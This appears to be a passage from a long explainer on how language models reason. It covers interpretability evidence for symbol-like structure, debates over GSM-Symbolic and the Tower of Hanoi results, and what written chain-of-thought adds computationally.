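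Gurnee and colleagues call the processing that survives removing these directions automatic and the rest flexible reasoning, but the distinction is not that clear. They list recalling a single fact as automatic, yet removing the directions also seriously hurt performance on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. They also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need these directions, which would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need them true by definition. The better evidence comes from pairs of tasks chosen in advance, such as naming a passage's language and continuing the passage.

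The lens can miss a concept that takes several tokens to name, because it has directions only for single tokens. It also shows little readable content in the first third of the network. The failed swaps may involve reasoning that the lens doesn't capture.

### Outside checks

Anthropic published invited responses to the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two commentators, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and that the report changed partly in response. Their commentary is expert scrutiny, but it isn't a replication.

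Workspace theory is a theory of consciousness, so the comparison raises the question of whether Claude has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position. *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, concludes that the findings don't settle the question.

The most extensive of these follow-ups on open models, Elie's *J-space, open models*, is also informal. An AI model largely designed, ran and wrote up the experiments, and Elie says he is not an expert in the field. The open models showed the same division into early, middle and late layers that Gurnee and colleagues had found in Claude. The experiments also tested whether the middle layers hold information for an especially long time, as the word "workspace" might suggest. In texts of 128 tokens, a small change to a middle layer of a Qwen model still had 56 per cent as much effect after 96 tokens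 as after 12. In texts of 4,096 tokens this fell to 26 per cent, and changes to the early layers lasted longer.

Those results concern where the directions appear and how long their effects last, not whether a model reasons with them. Gurnee and colleagues' main evidence on reasoning comes from Claude models, whose weights Anthropic doesn't release, so outside researchers would have to use open models to repeat the spider experiment.

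## Do symbols emerge inside the network?

Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside Claude changes which concept is active, but reasoning also depends on how concepts are combined. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same concepts, so a network that recorded only which concepts were present couldn't tell them apart. A symbolic program can distinguish them because it stores discrete elements in roles, such as biter = dog, and its rules apply to whatever fills each role.

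A transformer's code contains no symbolic roles or rules, just as Othello-GPT's contained no board, but training might still produce something that works like symbols. Some features of the architecture could help. Tokens are discrete, each has its own position in the residual stream, and attention can use one vector to find a position and another to copy information from it.

### A dilemma from 1988

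In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks offered no real alternative to symbols as an account of the mind. The argument, which Millière and Buckner summarise, has four steps:

1. Thought is *systematic*: anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". It is also *productive*: people can understand a virtually unlimited number of new sentences.
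2. These abilities require constituent structure. A thought has parts, such as Jerry, Paul and loving, which can change places, and mental processes respond to how the parts fit together.
3. Neural networks have no built-in constituents. They spread information across many units and learn statistical regularities.
4. A network therefore either fails to be systematic and productive, or succeeds by implementing a symbol system. In the second case the symbols explain the thinking, and the network explains only what the symbols are made of.

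Each step has critics. People are less systematic than step 1 suggests. Nobody can follow a sentence with a thousand nested clauses, so productivity describes an idealised speaker. Human reasoning also shows *content effects*, meaning that it depends on an argument's subject as well as its form. But people's systematicity still needs an explanation, since it would be very strange to meet an English speaker who understood "Jerry loves Paul" but not "Paul loves Jerry".

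Someone can accept that thought needs structure but deny that each constituent has to be a separate item, as it is in a conventional program. Step 3 is true of an untrained network, but we can't infer from it what a trained one contains. A network "merely implements" a symbol system only if it follows the symbolic rules exactly. If it follows them only approximately, the rules don't explain its deviations.

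### Who loves whom, in four numbers

In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a way for a vector to represent constituents without storing them in separate parts of the vector. He called the constituents *fillers* and their positions *roles*. For example, the fillers could be Jerry = (2, 1) and Paul = (0, 3), and the roles lover = (1, 1) and loved = (1, −1). Adding only the fillers gives (2, 4) whether Jerry loves Paul or Paul loves Jerry.

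Smolensky's method instead pairs each filler with its role using the *tensor product*, a grid that contains every number in the filler multiplied by every number in the role. The filler's first number supplies the top row and its second number the bottom row. Adding the grids for both pairs represents the whole sentence:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry as lover | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Paul as loved | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
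| **"Jerry loves Paul"** | 2, 2 | 4, −2 |
| Paul as lover | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Jerry as loved | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| **"Paul loves Jerry"** | 2, −2 | 4, 2 |

To find the lover in "Jerry loves Paul", we take a weighted sum of each row, using the numbers for "lover" as the weights, and divide by that role's squared length, which is 2:

top row: (2 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 2 = 2

bottom row: (4 × 1 − 2 × 1) / 2 = 1

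The result is (2, 1), which is Jerry. The same calculation with the numbers for "loved" gives (0, 3), which is Paul. This method works because the two roles are at right angles. If the roles aren't at right angles, the weights have to be different, but recovery is still exact as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others.

We can recover both names exactly, although the bottom row mixes them. The same four vectors represent both sentences, so a network that used this method would be systematic. A critic could still object that the constituents exist only in our arithmetic, unless the network's later layers use them.

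### Moving an adjective inside a language model

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks use tensor products without anyone having designed them to. Smolensky is one of the authors. They approximated a network's activations with the formula

activation ≈ W × (sum of filler ⊗ role) + b

where ⊗ stands for the tensor product, and W and b convert the grid into a vector of the network's size. The researchers decided which fillers and roles each input contained, then fitted the vectors for them, along with W and b, to the real activations.

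They applied this to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of Python code and rewrote sentences in three ways. They used the formula's values to replace the model's activations in every layer, for every part of the input that varied between problems. With the best choice of roles, accuracy on each task fell by no more than about 2.4 percentage points on average.

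This result is more informative because the formula can fail. In experiments on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters, a version that gave every letter the same role did poorly because it lost the order of the letters. The same version worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on their original order.

The researchers also edited the activations. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the vector for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS then usually responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit covering all six tasks, the model gave the intended output 90 per cent of the time on average. So for these tasks, contrary to the critic's objection, the later processing does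 depend on the constituents.

A network might instead store each pairing, such as "scientist as subject", as a separate concept, which Fodor and Pylyshyn would not count as constituent structure. But when McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula only to sentences in which "scientist" was not the subject, it also worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. If the pairing were a separate concept, the formula would have had no basis for predicting its vector.

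The method describes the structure of the activations but not how the network builds that structure. The researchers specified each word's role in the formula, and a good fit may include distinctions that the network doesn't make. They also generated the test sentences from a small grammar, and listing the fillers and roles in a page of ordinary prose would be much harder.

### Copying and binding

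Other researchers have looked for mechanisms inside the network that could implement symbolic rules. The simplest is the *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves the token that followed it. If a text introduces "Vera Lund" and later mentions "Vera", an induction head raises the probability of "Lund". It works with arbitrary tokens, so it follows a general rule, but the rule applies only when a token repeats.

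A model also has to remember which attribute belongs to whom. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models do this on some tasks by adding the same vector, a *binding ID*, to a name and its attribute. For "Alice is friendly and Bob is tall", the activations would be roughly

Alice + b₁, friendly + b₁, Bob + b₂, tall + b₂

When asked about Bob, the model finds b₂ at "Bob" and looks for the attribute that carries b₂.

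Addition is enough here only because a transformer keeps each word at its own position. If it added both names into a single vector, the sum would be Alice + b₁ + Bob + b₂, and there would be no way to tell which ID went with which name. A tensor product avoids this by multiplying each name's vector by its ID's vector before adding the results. The transformer's separate positions therefore do part of the job that roles do in Smolensky's scheme.

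### Three stages for one pattern

The most detailed account of symbol-like processing comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models prompts like this one, with some punctuation removed:

iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe …

Each group follows the pattern ABA, so the answer is "ks". If the pattern were ABB, the answer would be "ixe". The researchers chose the tokens at random, so a model couldn't rely on associations between particular tokens. Psychologists had used the same kind of pattern in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time after two examples.

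They propose that three kinds of attention head produce the answer, one after another:

| Heads | Layers | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | Early | At the second "iac", attend to the first "iac" and record that this item repeats the first one (A) |
| Symbolic induction heads | Middle | At the end of the prompt, attend to the last item of each complete group and predict that the next item is also an A |
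| Retrieval heads | Late | Find the A in the incomplete group and fetch its token, "ks" |

The middle stage is like an induction head that works with A and B instead of the tokens. But the two mechanisms use mostly different heads, since a head's score on one hardly predicted its score on the other (correlation of 0.11).

To show that a head carried the role and not the token, the researchers patched activations between two prompts with the same answer:

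- ABA: iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe …
- ABB: ilege iac iac / yi ptest ptest / ixe ks …

Both prompts have the answer "ks", but in the ABB prompt "ks" is the second item of its group. If a head carries only the token, copying its activation from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should leave the answer as "ks". If the head carries the role, the model should shift towards "ixe", the second item of the ABA prompt's last group, which is wrong for both prompts.

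Patching the early and middle heads had this effect. For the late heads, the researchers used two ABA prompts with the tokens in their last groups in opposite orders, and patching these heads moved the token itself.

They also removed heads of each of the three kinds, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to lower the probability as much.

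Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 other models. All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models had the three kinds of head and solved the task almost perfectly after ten examples. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. The same stages appeared in puzzles about alphabetical order and in verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms.

### How symbolic are the symbols?

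A symbol in a computer program is the same whatever it stands for. The early and middle heads in Llama did not fully meet this standard, because their outputs for A also contained some information about the particular token. The researchers trained a classifier to read the pattern from the outputs for one set of tokens. It was more than 98 per cent accurate on completely different tokens, so part of the output represents the pattern in a general form. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues said that the model probably only approximates their three-stage account, and suggested that the leftover token information might explain why language models, like people, show content effects.

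A symbol system should also use the same mechanisms for different subjects. The heads that mattered for the ABA patterns overlapped with those for the alphabet puzzles, but the verbal analogies depended largely on different ones. So although the same three stages describe all these tasks, each kind of task may have its own version of them, which would be less like a general-purpose symbol system.

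The patterns are also very simple. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on a one-example version of the task. This partial replication wasn't independent, because Taylor Webb worked on both studies. Symbol abstraction heads appeared, but the other two kinds didn't. Instead, the networks kept both candidate tokens in separate parts of the residual stream and moved the one that fit the pattern into the part that determines the output. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), a transformer with only two layers learned to continue abstract patterns.

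To measure how far a network relied on abstract roles, Li and Webb averaged its activations at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. They then subtracted one average and added the other, and counted how often the network switched to the answer for the opposite pattern. The result depended strongly on the variety of the training data:

| Training data | Prompts that switched |
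|---|---|
| Two patterns, 50 different tokens | 0% |
| Two patterns, 100 tokens | 5% |
| Two patterns, 500 or more tokens | Close to 100% |
| Ten patterns, 100 tokens | 95% |

The network trained on two patterns and 100 tokens solved new problems even though the edit rarely worked on it, so it apparently used a different method. The researchers made these measurements when each network first became accurate. With much longer training, the edit also began to work on the networks trained on few tokens, a delay that resembles grokking.

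Li and Webb then tried a plain network with no attention, and the edit worked every time. They conclude that varied data matter more than the architecture. But the test may be too easy. With two patterns and one example, the network needs to store only whether to copy the first or the second token. Any network that stores this choice in the same direction for all tokens would pass. The stored choice is an abstract variable with a causal role, which is a real finding, but it is much less than the constituent structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

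### Training for systematicity

A network that represents constituent structure should be able to handle familiar words in new combinations. In controlled tests, standard transformers do this almost perfectly when the grammatical structure is familiar, for example when a word they have seen only as a subject appears as an object. They fail almost completely when the structure is new, for example when phrases are nested more deeply than in training, as in "the cup on the table in the room". A later study traced some of these failures to artefacts in the format of the test's answers, and transformers did considerably better after the researchers adjusted the training data.

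In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried to teach systematicity directly. They trained a transformer on many small invented languages, each with its own rules, so it had to work out each one from a few examples. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle, "lug" a blue one, and "fep" after a word "three times". After seeing "dax fep" with three red circles, the network should answer "lug fep" with three blue ones.

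The network was as accurate as people on new instructions and made some of the same characteristic mistakes. Millière and Buckner report that critics found it much less systematic outside these conditions. It failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned, and its answers depended on which label went with which meaning. It also couldn't handle more repetitions than its training had included, whereas a rule for "repeat n times" would have no such limit.

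These results are evidence that a standard network can behave as systematically as people do on such a task, but they don't show that it has learned rules that hold without exception. People also make unsystematic mistakes, so whether the network's mistakes count as a failure depends on whether it is compared with people or with a perfect rule-follower.

### Vindication or refutation?

A defender of symbols can read these findings as the second half of the 1988 dilemma coming true. Networks became good at abstract reasoning, and researchers found variables, binding and rules inside them. Yang and colleagues say their results can be seen as vindicating the claim that human thought needs some form of symbol processing. McCoy and colleagues take their findings as evidence that symbolic structure is important for intelligent behaviour, since networks develop it without being designed to.

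Connectionists, who explain thought through networks of simple units, can cite the same experiments. Nobody built the variables into the network, which counts against the view that abstract reasoning needs innate symbols. The variables also carry traces of content, and varied data seem to matter more than architecture. On this reading, "A" is a convenient summary of what the vectors do. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) defends a similar view of human thought, in which symbols describe the underlying processes but are not their building blocks. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) argues that language models combine the two traditions.

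This disagreement is partly about words. If any network that reasons well counts as implementing symbols, no experiment could count against the dilemma. But the two sides make different predictions about the remainder of the activations, outside the symbolic part. If the symbols explain the reasoning, the remainder is noise, and a network should reason at least as well without it. If the symbols only summarize the reasoning, the remainder should contribute to it, and removing the remainder should change what the network can do or which mistakes it makes.

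One result favours the defenders of symbols. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activation at the full stop. The network often reconstructed complex sentences much better from the tensor-product version of the activation than from the real one, although it had been trained on real ones. They conclude that the real activations contain the same structure in a noisier form. But this experiment tested reconstruction, not reasoning. When they replaced the activations of GPT-OSS, which does reason about its input, they compared how many answers were right, not whether the model made the same mistakes.

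Syllogisms would allow a sharper test, because GPT-OSS gets about a quarter of them wrong. Researchers could write syllogisms of the same form with believable and unbelievable conclusions, then check whether the model still favours believable conclusions after the replacement. If the preference disappears and the model reasons better, content was interfering with a symbolic process. If accuracy on familiar subjects falls, the model was using information that the symbolic description leaves out.

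## What do failures on altered problems show, and what does writing out the steps add?

Someone who has understood a word problem about apples can solve the same problem about pears. If a language model solves the first but fails the second, sceptics conclude that it matched the first to similar problems in its training data instead of working out the answer. Like the inference from failed detours to a faulty map of Manhattan, this one needs care. The altered problem must be as hard as the original, and even a real drop in accuracy doesn't show what went wrong.

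### New numbers for old sums

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the best-known argument of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 questions that need the same steps as the originals. In other versions, they added either further conditions, such as a discount on a large phone bill, or a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They gave 25 models eight worked examples and had them write out their steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

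| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps seen in training. Their results for new names and numbers only weakly support this. GPT-4o did as well on the new questions as on the original ones, and o1-mini did slightly better. The researchers reported a statistically significant drop for most of the other models, but their test treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact. They concede that the drops would not be significant under a test proposed by Desi Ivanova and colleagues,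 which treats both scores as samples.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the comparison on 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and this difference accounted for half of the remaining significant results. Five of the eight models showed no significant change under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short Python program. A small effect may still exist in some of these models, but the results of changing the numbers don't show that language models in general are pattern matchers.

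### Five small kiwis

The re-analysis didn't cover questions with irrelevant clauses, where accuracy drops much more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many similar sentences that did call for subtraction. If so, the models used a heuristic, like the network that took a ruler as a sign of malignancy. But school problems rarely mention a number that doesn't matter, so a reader might also take the sentence as a hint that small kiwis don't count. Tests on models can't show whether schoolchildren would make the same mistake. A mistake by o1-preview is harder to excuse. The question gave today's prices, asked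 what someone should pay now and mentioned that prices were 10 per cent lower last year, and the model took 10 per cent off.

The researchers also showed the models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause, then asked the version that included it. This did little for some models, but others improved greatly even though they were worse at the original questions. Those models could evidently do the right calculation, so their earlier failures don't show that they were unable to do it.

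Newer models are less sensitive to some changes in wording. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5 on 256 syllogisms, each in four forms. GPT-5's decisions were 99.6 per cent accurate when the syllogisms used ordinary words and 100 per cent when they used long random symbols. But about 10 per cent of the correct decisions about random symbols came with a wrong explanation, which these accuracy figures don't reflect.

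### Towers too tall to finish

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), a group at Apple that included several of the same researchers, tested models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. They gave the models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

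Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models, both kinds failed almost every time. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although most were far from their output limits. Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The paper concludes that these models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

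*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the tests did not separate reasoning from the ability to type out long answers. It also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river under rules about who may be left together. With six or more pairs, a three-person boat is too small to get everyone across.

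The revised version of the Apple paper leaves out those puzzles and the towers of more than 12 discs. Its remaining evidence is harder to attribute to output limits. With eight discs, the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255. They also mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves.

An early first mistake is still compatible with a model that knows how to solve the puzzle. Suppose a solver makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time, regardless of the size of the tower:

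| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This solver's accuracy also collapses, and its first mistake comes after about 100 moves on average, regardless of how many are left. Putting the algorithm in the prompt wouldn't help, because the solver already has the right method. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether a related factor, the random choice of tokens, causes the errors. They switched the randomness off in DeepSeek-R1, and the model failed at eight discs, where it had previously solved 18.2 per cent of the puzzles. So random choice isn't the cause, though a network can also make mistakes without it.

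A constant error rate can't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12. It also solved the 31-move tower puzzle almost every time but failed the 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that long River Crossing solutions are rare on the web. That would support the sceptics, because performance would depend on familiarity. But the two puzzles also differ in other ways, such as how many options a player has at each step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

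Output limits still complicate such tests. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested seven open reasoning models, with 14 to 120 billion weights, on whether a set of logical conditions could all be true together. One model often reached its output limit before giving a usable answer. Others could score well by answering "yes" too often, so the experimenters also asked for an example that satisfied every condition and checked it.

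### Missing, unused or badly tested

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made the sceptics' case for decades. He led the 1999 experiment on infants and ABA patterns, and both Apple papers cite his book *The Algebraic Mind*. In it, he argued that people apply rules to variables, whatever their values, while the neural networks of the time extended a rule only to cases like those in their training. More recently, he has argued that a system that understands a situation should keep a stable record of it, update the record as things change and consult it before acting. Language models can state the rules of chess and still propose illegal moves, so Marcus concludes that they lack robust models of the world. The world-model advocates described in Transformer similarly suspect that language models are often unreliable on long tasks because they need a better grasp of cause and effect.

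The best answer to Marcus is that illegal moves don't show that a language model lacks a world model. The random-walk taxi model sometimes took impossible turns, but researchers found nearly every Manhattan intersection represented inside it. Marcus can reply that an internal map isn't robust if it stops guiding behaviour on a long ride, and the taxi model fails by that standard. Experiments like this one therefore undermine his argument that errors show a missing world model, but not his complaint that language models are unreliable.

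Linguists make a related distinction between *competence*, what a speaker knows, and *performance*, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Someone who knows how to multiply will still make mistakes with ten-digit numbers. For language models, a failure can have at least three sources:

| Source of the failure | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the structure | The shortest-path taxi models have no detailed map | Probes do no better than controls, and hints or other formats don't help |
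| The model has the structure but doesn't use it | Gemma's activations reflect a grid of words, but its answers don't | A different prompt, or an edit to the activations, restores the right answer |
| The test is at fault | River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three | A correct program fails too, or clearer wording removes the failure |

For the Tower of Hanoi, one could show the model a position from the middle of a solution and ask only for the next move. If it answered reliably, its failures on the whole puzzle would come from losing track over a long answer. For the kiwis, one could first ask whether small kiwis count towards the total. A model that answers yes and then leaves them out has knowledge that it isn't using. Lepori and colleagues tried something similar with their grids of words. The reasoning models did better when the prompt gave more guidance about the layout, so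 some of their mistakes came from failing to work out the layout rather than failing to apply the rule.

### Following the cups on paper

Writing out the steps, known as *chain of thought*, changes what a transformer can compute. The cup puzzle shows how. Its eight swaps take three rounds of pairwise combination when a network has to answer at once. A network that can write might instead produce these lines:

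| Swapped positions | New order |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1–2 | B A C D E |
| 2–3 | B C A D E |
| 4–5 | B C A E D |
| 1–4 | E C A B D |
| 3–5 | E C D B A |
| 1–2 | C E D B A |
| 2–4 | C B D E A |
| 3–4 | C B E D A |

The written order serves as memory, so the network needs only the line above and the next swap to write each line. Because it can do this the same way every time, a thousand swaps need a thousand lines but no extra layers.

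Writing out the steps also allows longer chains of computation, because each written token re-enters the network at the first layer. A 12-layer network that writes eight tokens before its answer makes nine passes, so it can chain up to 9 × 12 = 108 layers of computation.

The method has its own weakness, because a mistake in one line carries over to all the later ones unless the model notices it.

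### How much the steps allow

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of written tokens allowed. They compare transformers with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME*(t(n)² + n²)

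TIME(t(n)) contains the problems a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps, and CoT(t(n)) contains those that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. The asterisk means the bound ignores logarithmic factors.

The first half of the formula means that t written tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine. Each token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and which way it moved along the tape. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the network adds up the moves to find that position, then uses attention to find the symbol last written there. The second half comes from the computation needed to run the transformer, because generating each new token may require attention to all the earlier ones.

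| Written tokens | What some transformer can then do |
|---|---|
| None | Too little, on standard conjectures, to follow five cups through sequences of every length |
| About log n | Little more, as far as anyone knows |
| About n | Follow any finite automaton, including the five cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews results showing that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of tokens is unlimited.

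These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The constructions also use an idealised form of attention, a modified normalisation step and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple algorithm produces each move, so a transformer that wrote the moves down could in principle solve towers far taller than those on which the tested models failed. Those failures therefore don't reflect a limit of the architecture.

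### Text as a symbol system

A written line such as "C B D E A" is clearly symbolic, because it has discrete parts in definite places and the letter C is the same token wherever it occurs. So a model that solves the cup puzzle by writing such lines is using explicit symbols, even though nobody built symbols into its layers.

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the text serves as a Turing machine's tape, and the network serves as its control unit, which determines what to write next. Only the text consists of explicit symbols. The rules for getting from one line to the next are in the weights, and they may be general rules, heuristics or a mixture. Success with chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that there are symbols inside the network. It is also weak evidence against the view that reasoning needs symbols, since the text and network together form a system that has them.

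People rely on written symbols too. Few of us could multiply two ten-digit numbers without paper, and we don't usually say that the paper does the reasoning. But anyone making a claim about what a network has learned should specify whether they mean what it can do in a single forward pass or what it can do with the steps it writes out.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A model could write plausible steps but reach its answer some other way, as Claude did when it described the schoolbook method for adding 36 and 59. We could test this directly in the cup puzzle by changing the fifth swap's line from "E C D B A" to "E C D A B" and letting the model continue. If it relies on the written steps, it should finish with "C A E D B" instead of "C B E D A".

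The effect of writing out the steps depends on the task. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) compared written reasoning with immediate answers on 25 tasks. Written reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, from 9 to 85 per cent on GSM8K, but lowered it from 63 to 53 per cent on film recommendations. When Lepori and colleagues removed the reasoning from two Gemini models, Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently did worse on their word-grid tasks, but the smaller Flash model sometimes did substantially better.

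A model's written reasoning may produce useful activations even when it ends in a wrong answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) transplanted activations from a model's written reasoning into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately. Some transplants led to the correct answer even though the original reasoning had not.

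Mehrafarin and Konstas extended this experiment:

1. Ask the model to reason in writing, and save a late-layer activation for each token it writes.
2. Ask it to answer immediately, but replace the activation at the end of the prompt with one of the saved activations.
3. Repeat this for every saved activation, and sort them by whether the answer was correct.
4. Average the successful activations and subtract half the average of the failed ones, which gives a direction for that question.
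5. Run the immediate-answer prompt again, with its last activation turned to point in that direction.

| Condition | Llama 3.1, average accuracy | Qwen2.5, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Average of the question's failed activations | 9% | 16% |
| One direction for the whole task | 46% | 50% |

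With the question's own direction, the models wrote 19 tokens on average, about a tenth as many as in ordinary written reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that written reasoning isn't the shortest route to the correct answer.

That conclusion needs a large qualification, because the correct answer determines which activations count as successful. If the answer to a question is "yes", any activation that makes the model say "yes" counts as a success, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Averaging those activations would give a direction for saying "yes", and averaging the others would give a direction for saying "no". The first would always produce the right answer to that question and the second the wrong one, without the model solving the problem.

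Models are less likely to get the right answer by chance on GSM8K, where the answer can be almost any number. There, Llama did only as well with the directions as with written reasoning, and Qwen did worse. But on a second arithmetic task, Llama did better with the directions than with written reasoning, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

The directions also depend on reasoning that the model has already written. When Mehrafarin and Konstas tried to predict them from the immediate-answer prompt alone, accuracy was the same as without them. On GSM8K, Llama still wrote an average of 39 tokens, mostly bare calculations, compared with 179 in ordinary written reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that much of the usual wording is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the models could do without the intermediate results.

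### What high scores leave open

Recent progress in mathematics has made it harder to argue that language models do badly on problems unlike those in their training data, as they should if they only matched patterns. Lepori and colleagues list competition mathematics among the tasks that once seemed out of reach but have since seen substantial progress. In 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. New problems can still resemble old ones, but the model could not have memorized the answers to the new ones.

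Such a result is strong evidence of what a system can do, but it reveals little about how the system does it. The system could have built a compact model of each problem and planned with it, or combined a very large stock of heuristics with many attempts. Researchers would still need to intervene on the activations to tell these apart. A high score on hard problems also doesn't guarantee that a system will ignore irrelevant details, such as a remark that five of the kiwis being counted are smaller than average.

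A score may also depend partly on the *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and manages what stays in its context. If a harness preserves the right notes about a puzzle, the model no longer has to keep track of everything itself, just as the written orders spare it from tracking the cups in its activations. The same model in two harnesses is therefore two different systems, and their scores can differ. Tools also change what a score measures. A model that writes a ten-line program for the Tower of Hanoi and runs it will make no mistakes, whatever the number of discs. This shows that the model can produce a correct algorithm, which is a real ability, but the computer does the part that Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test, so they excluded tools.
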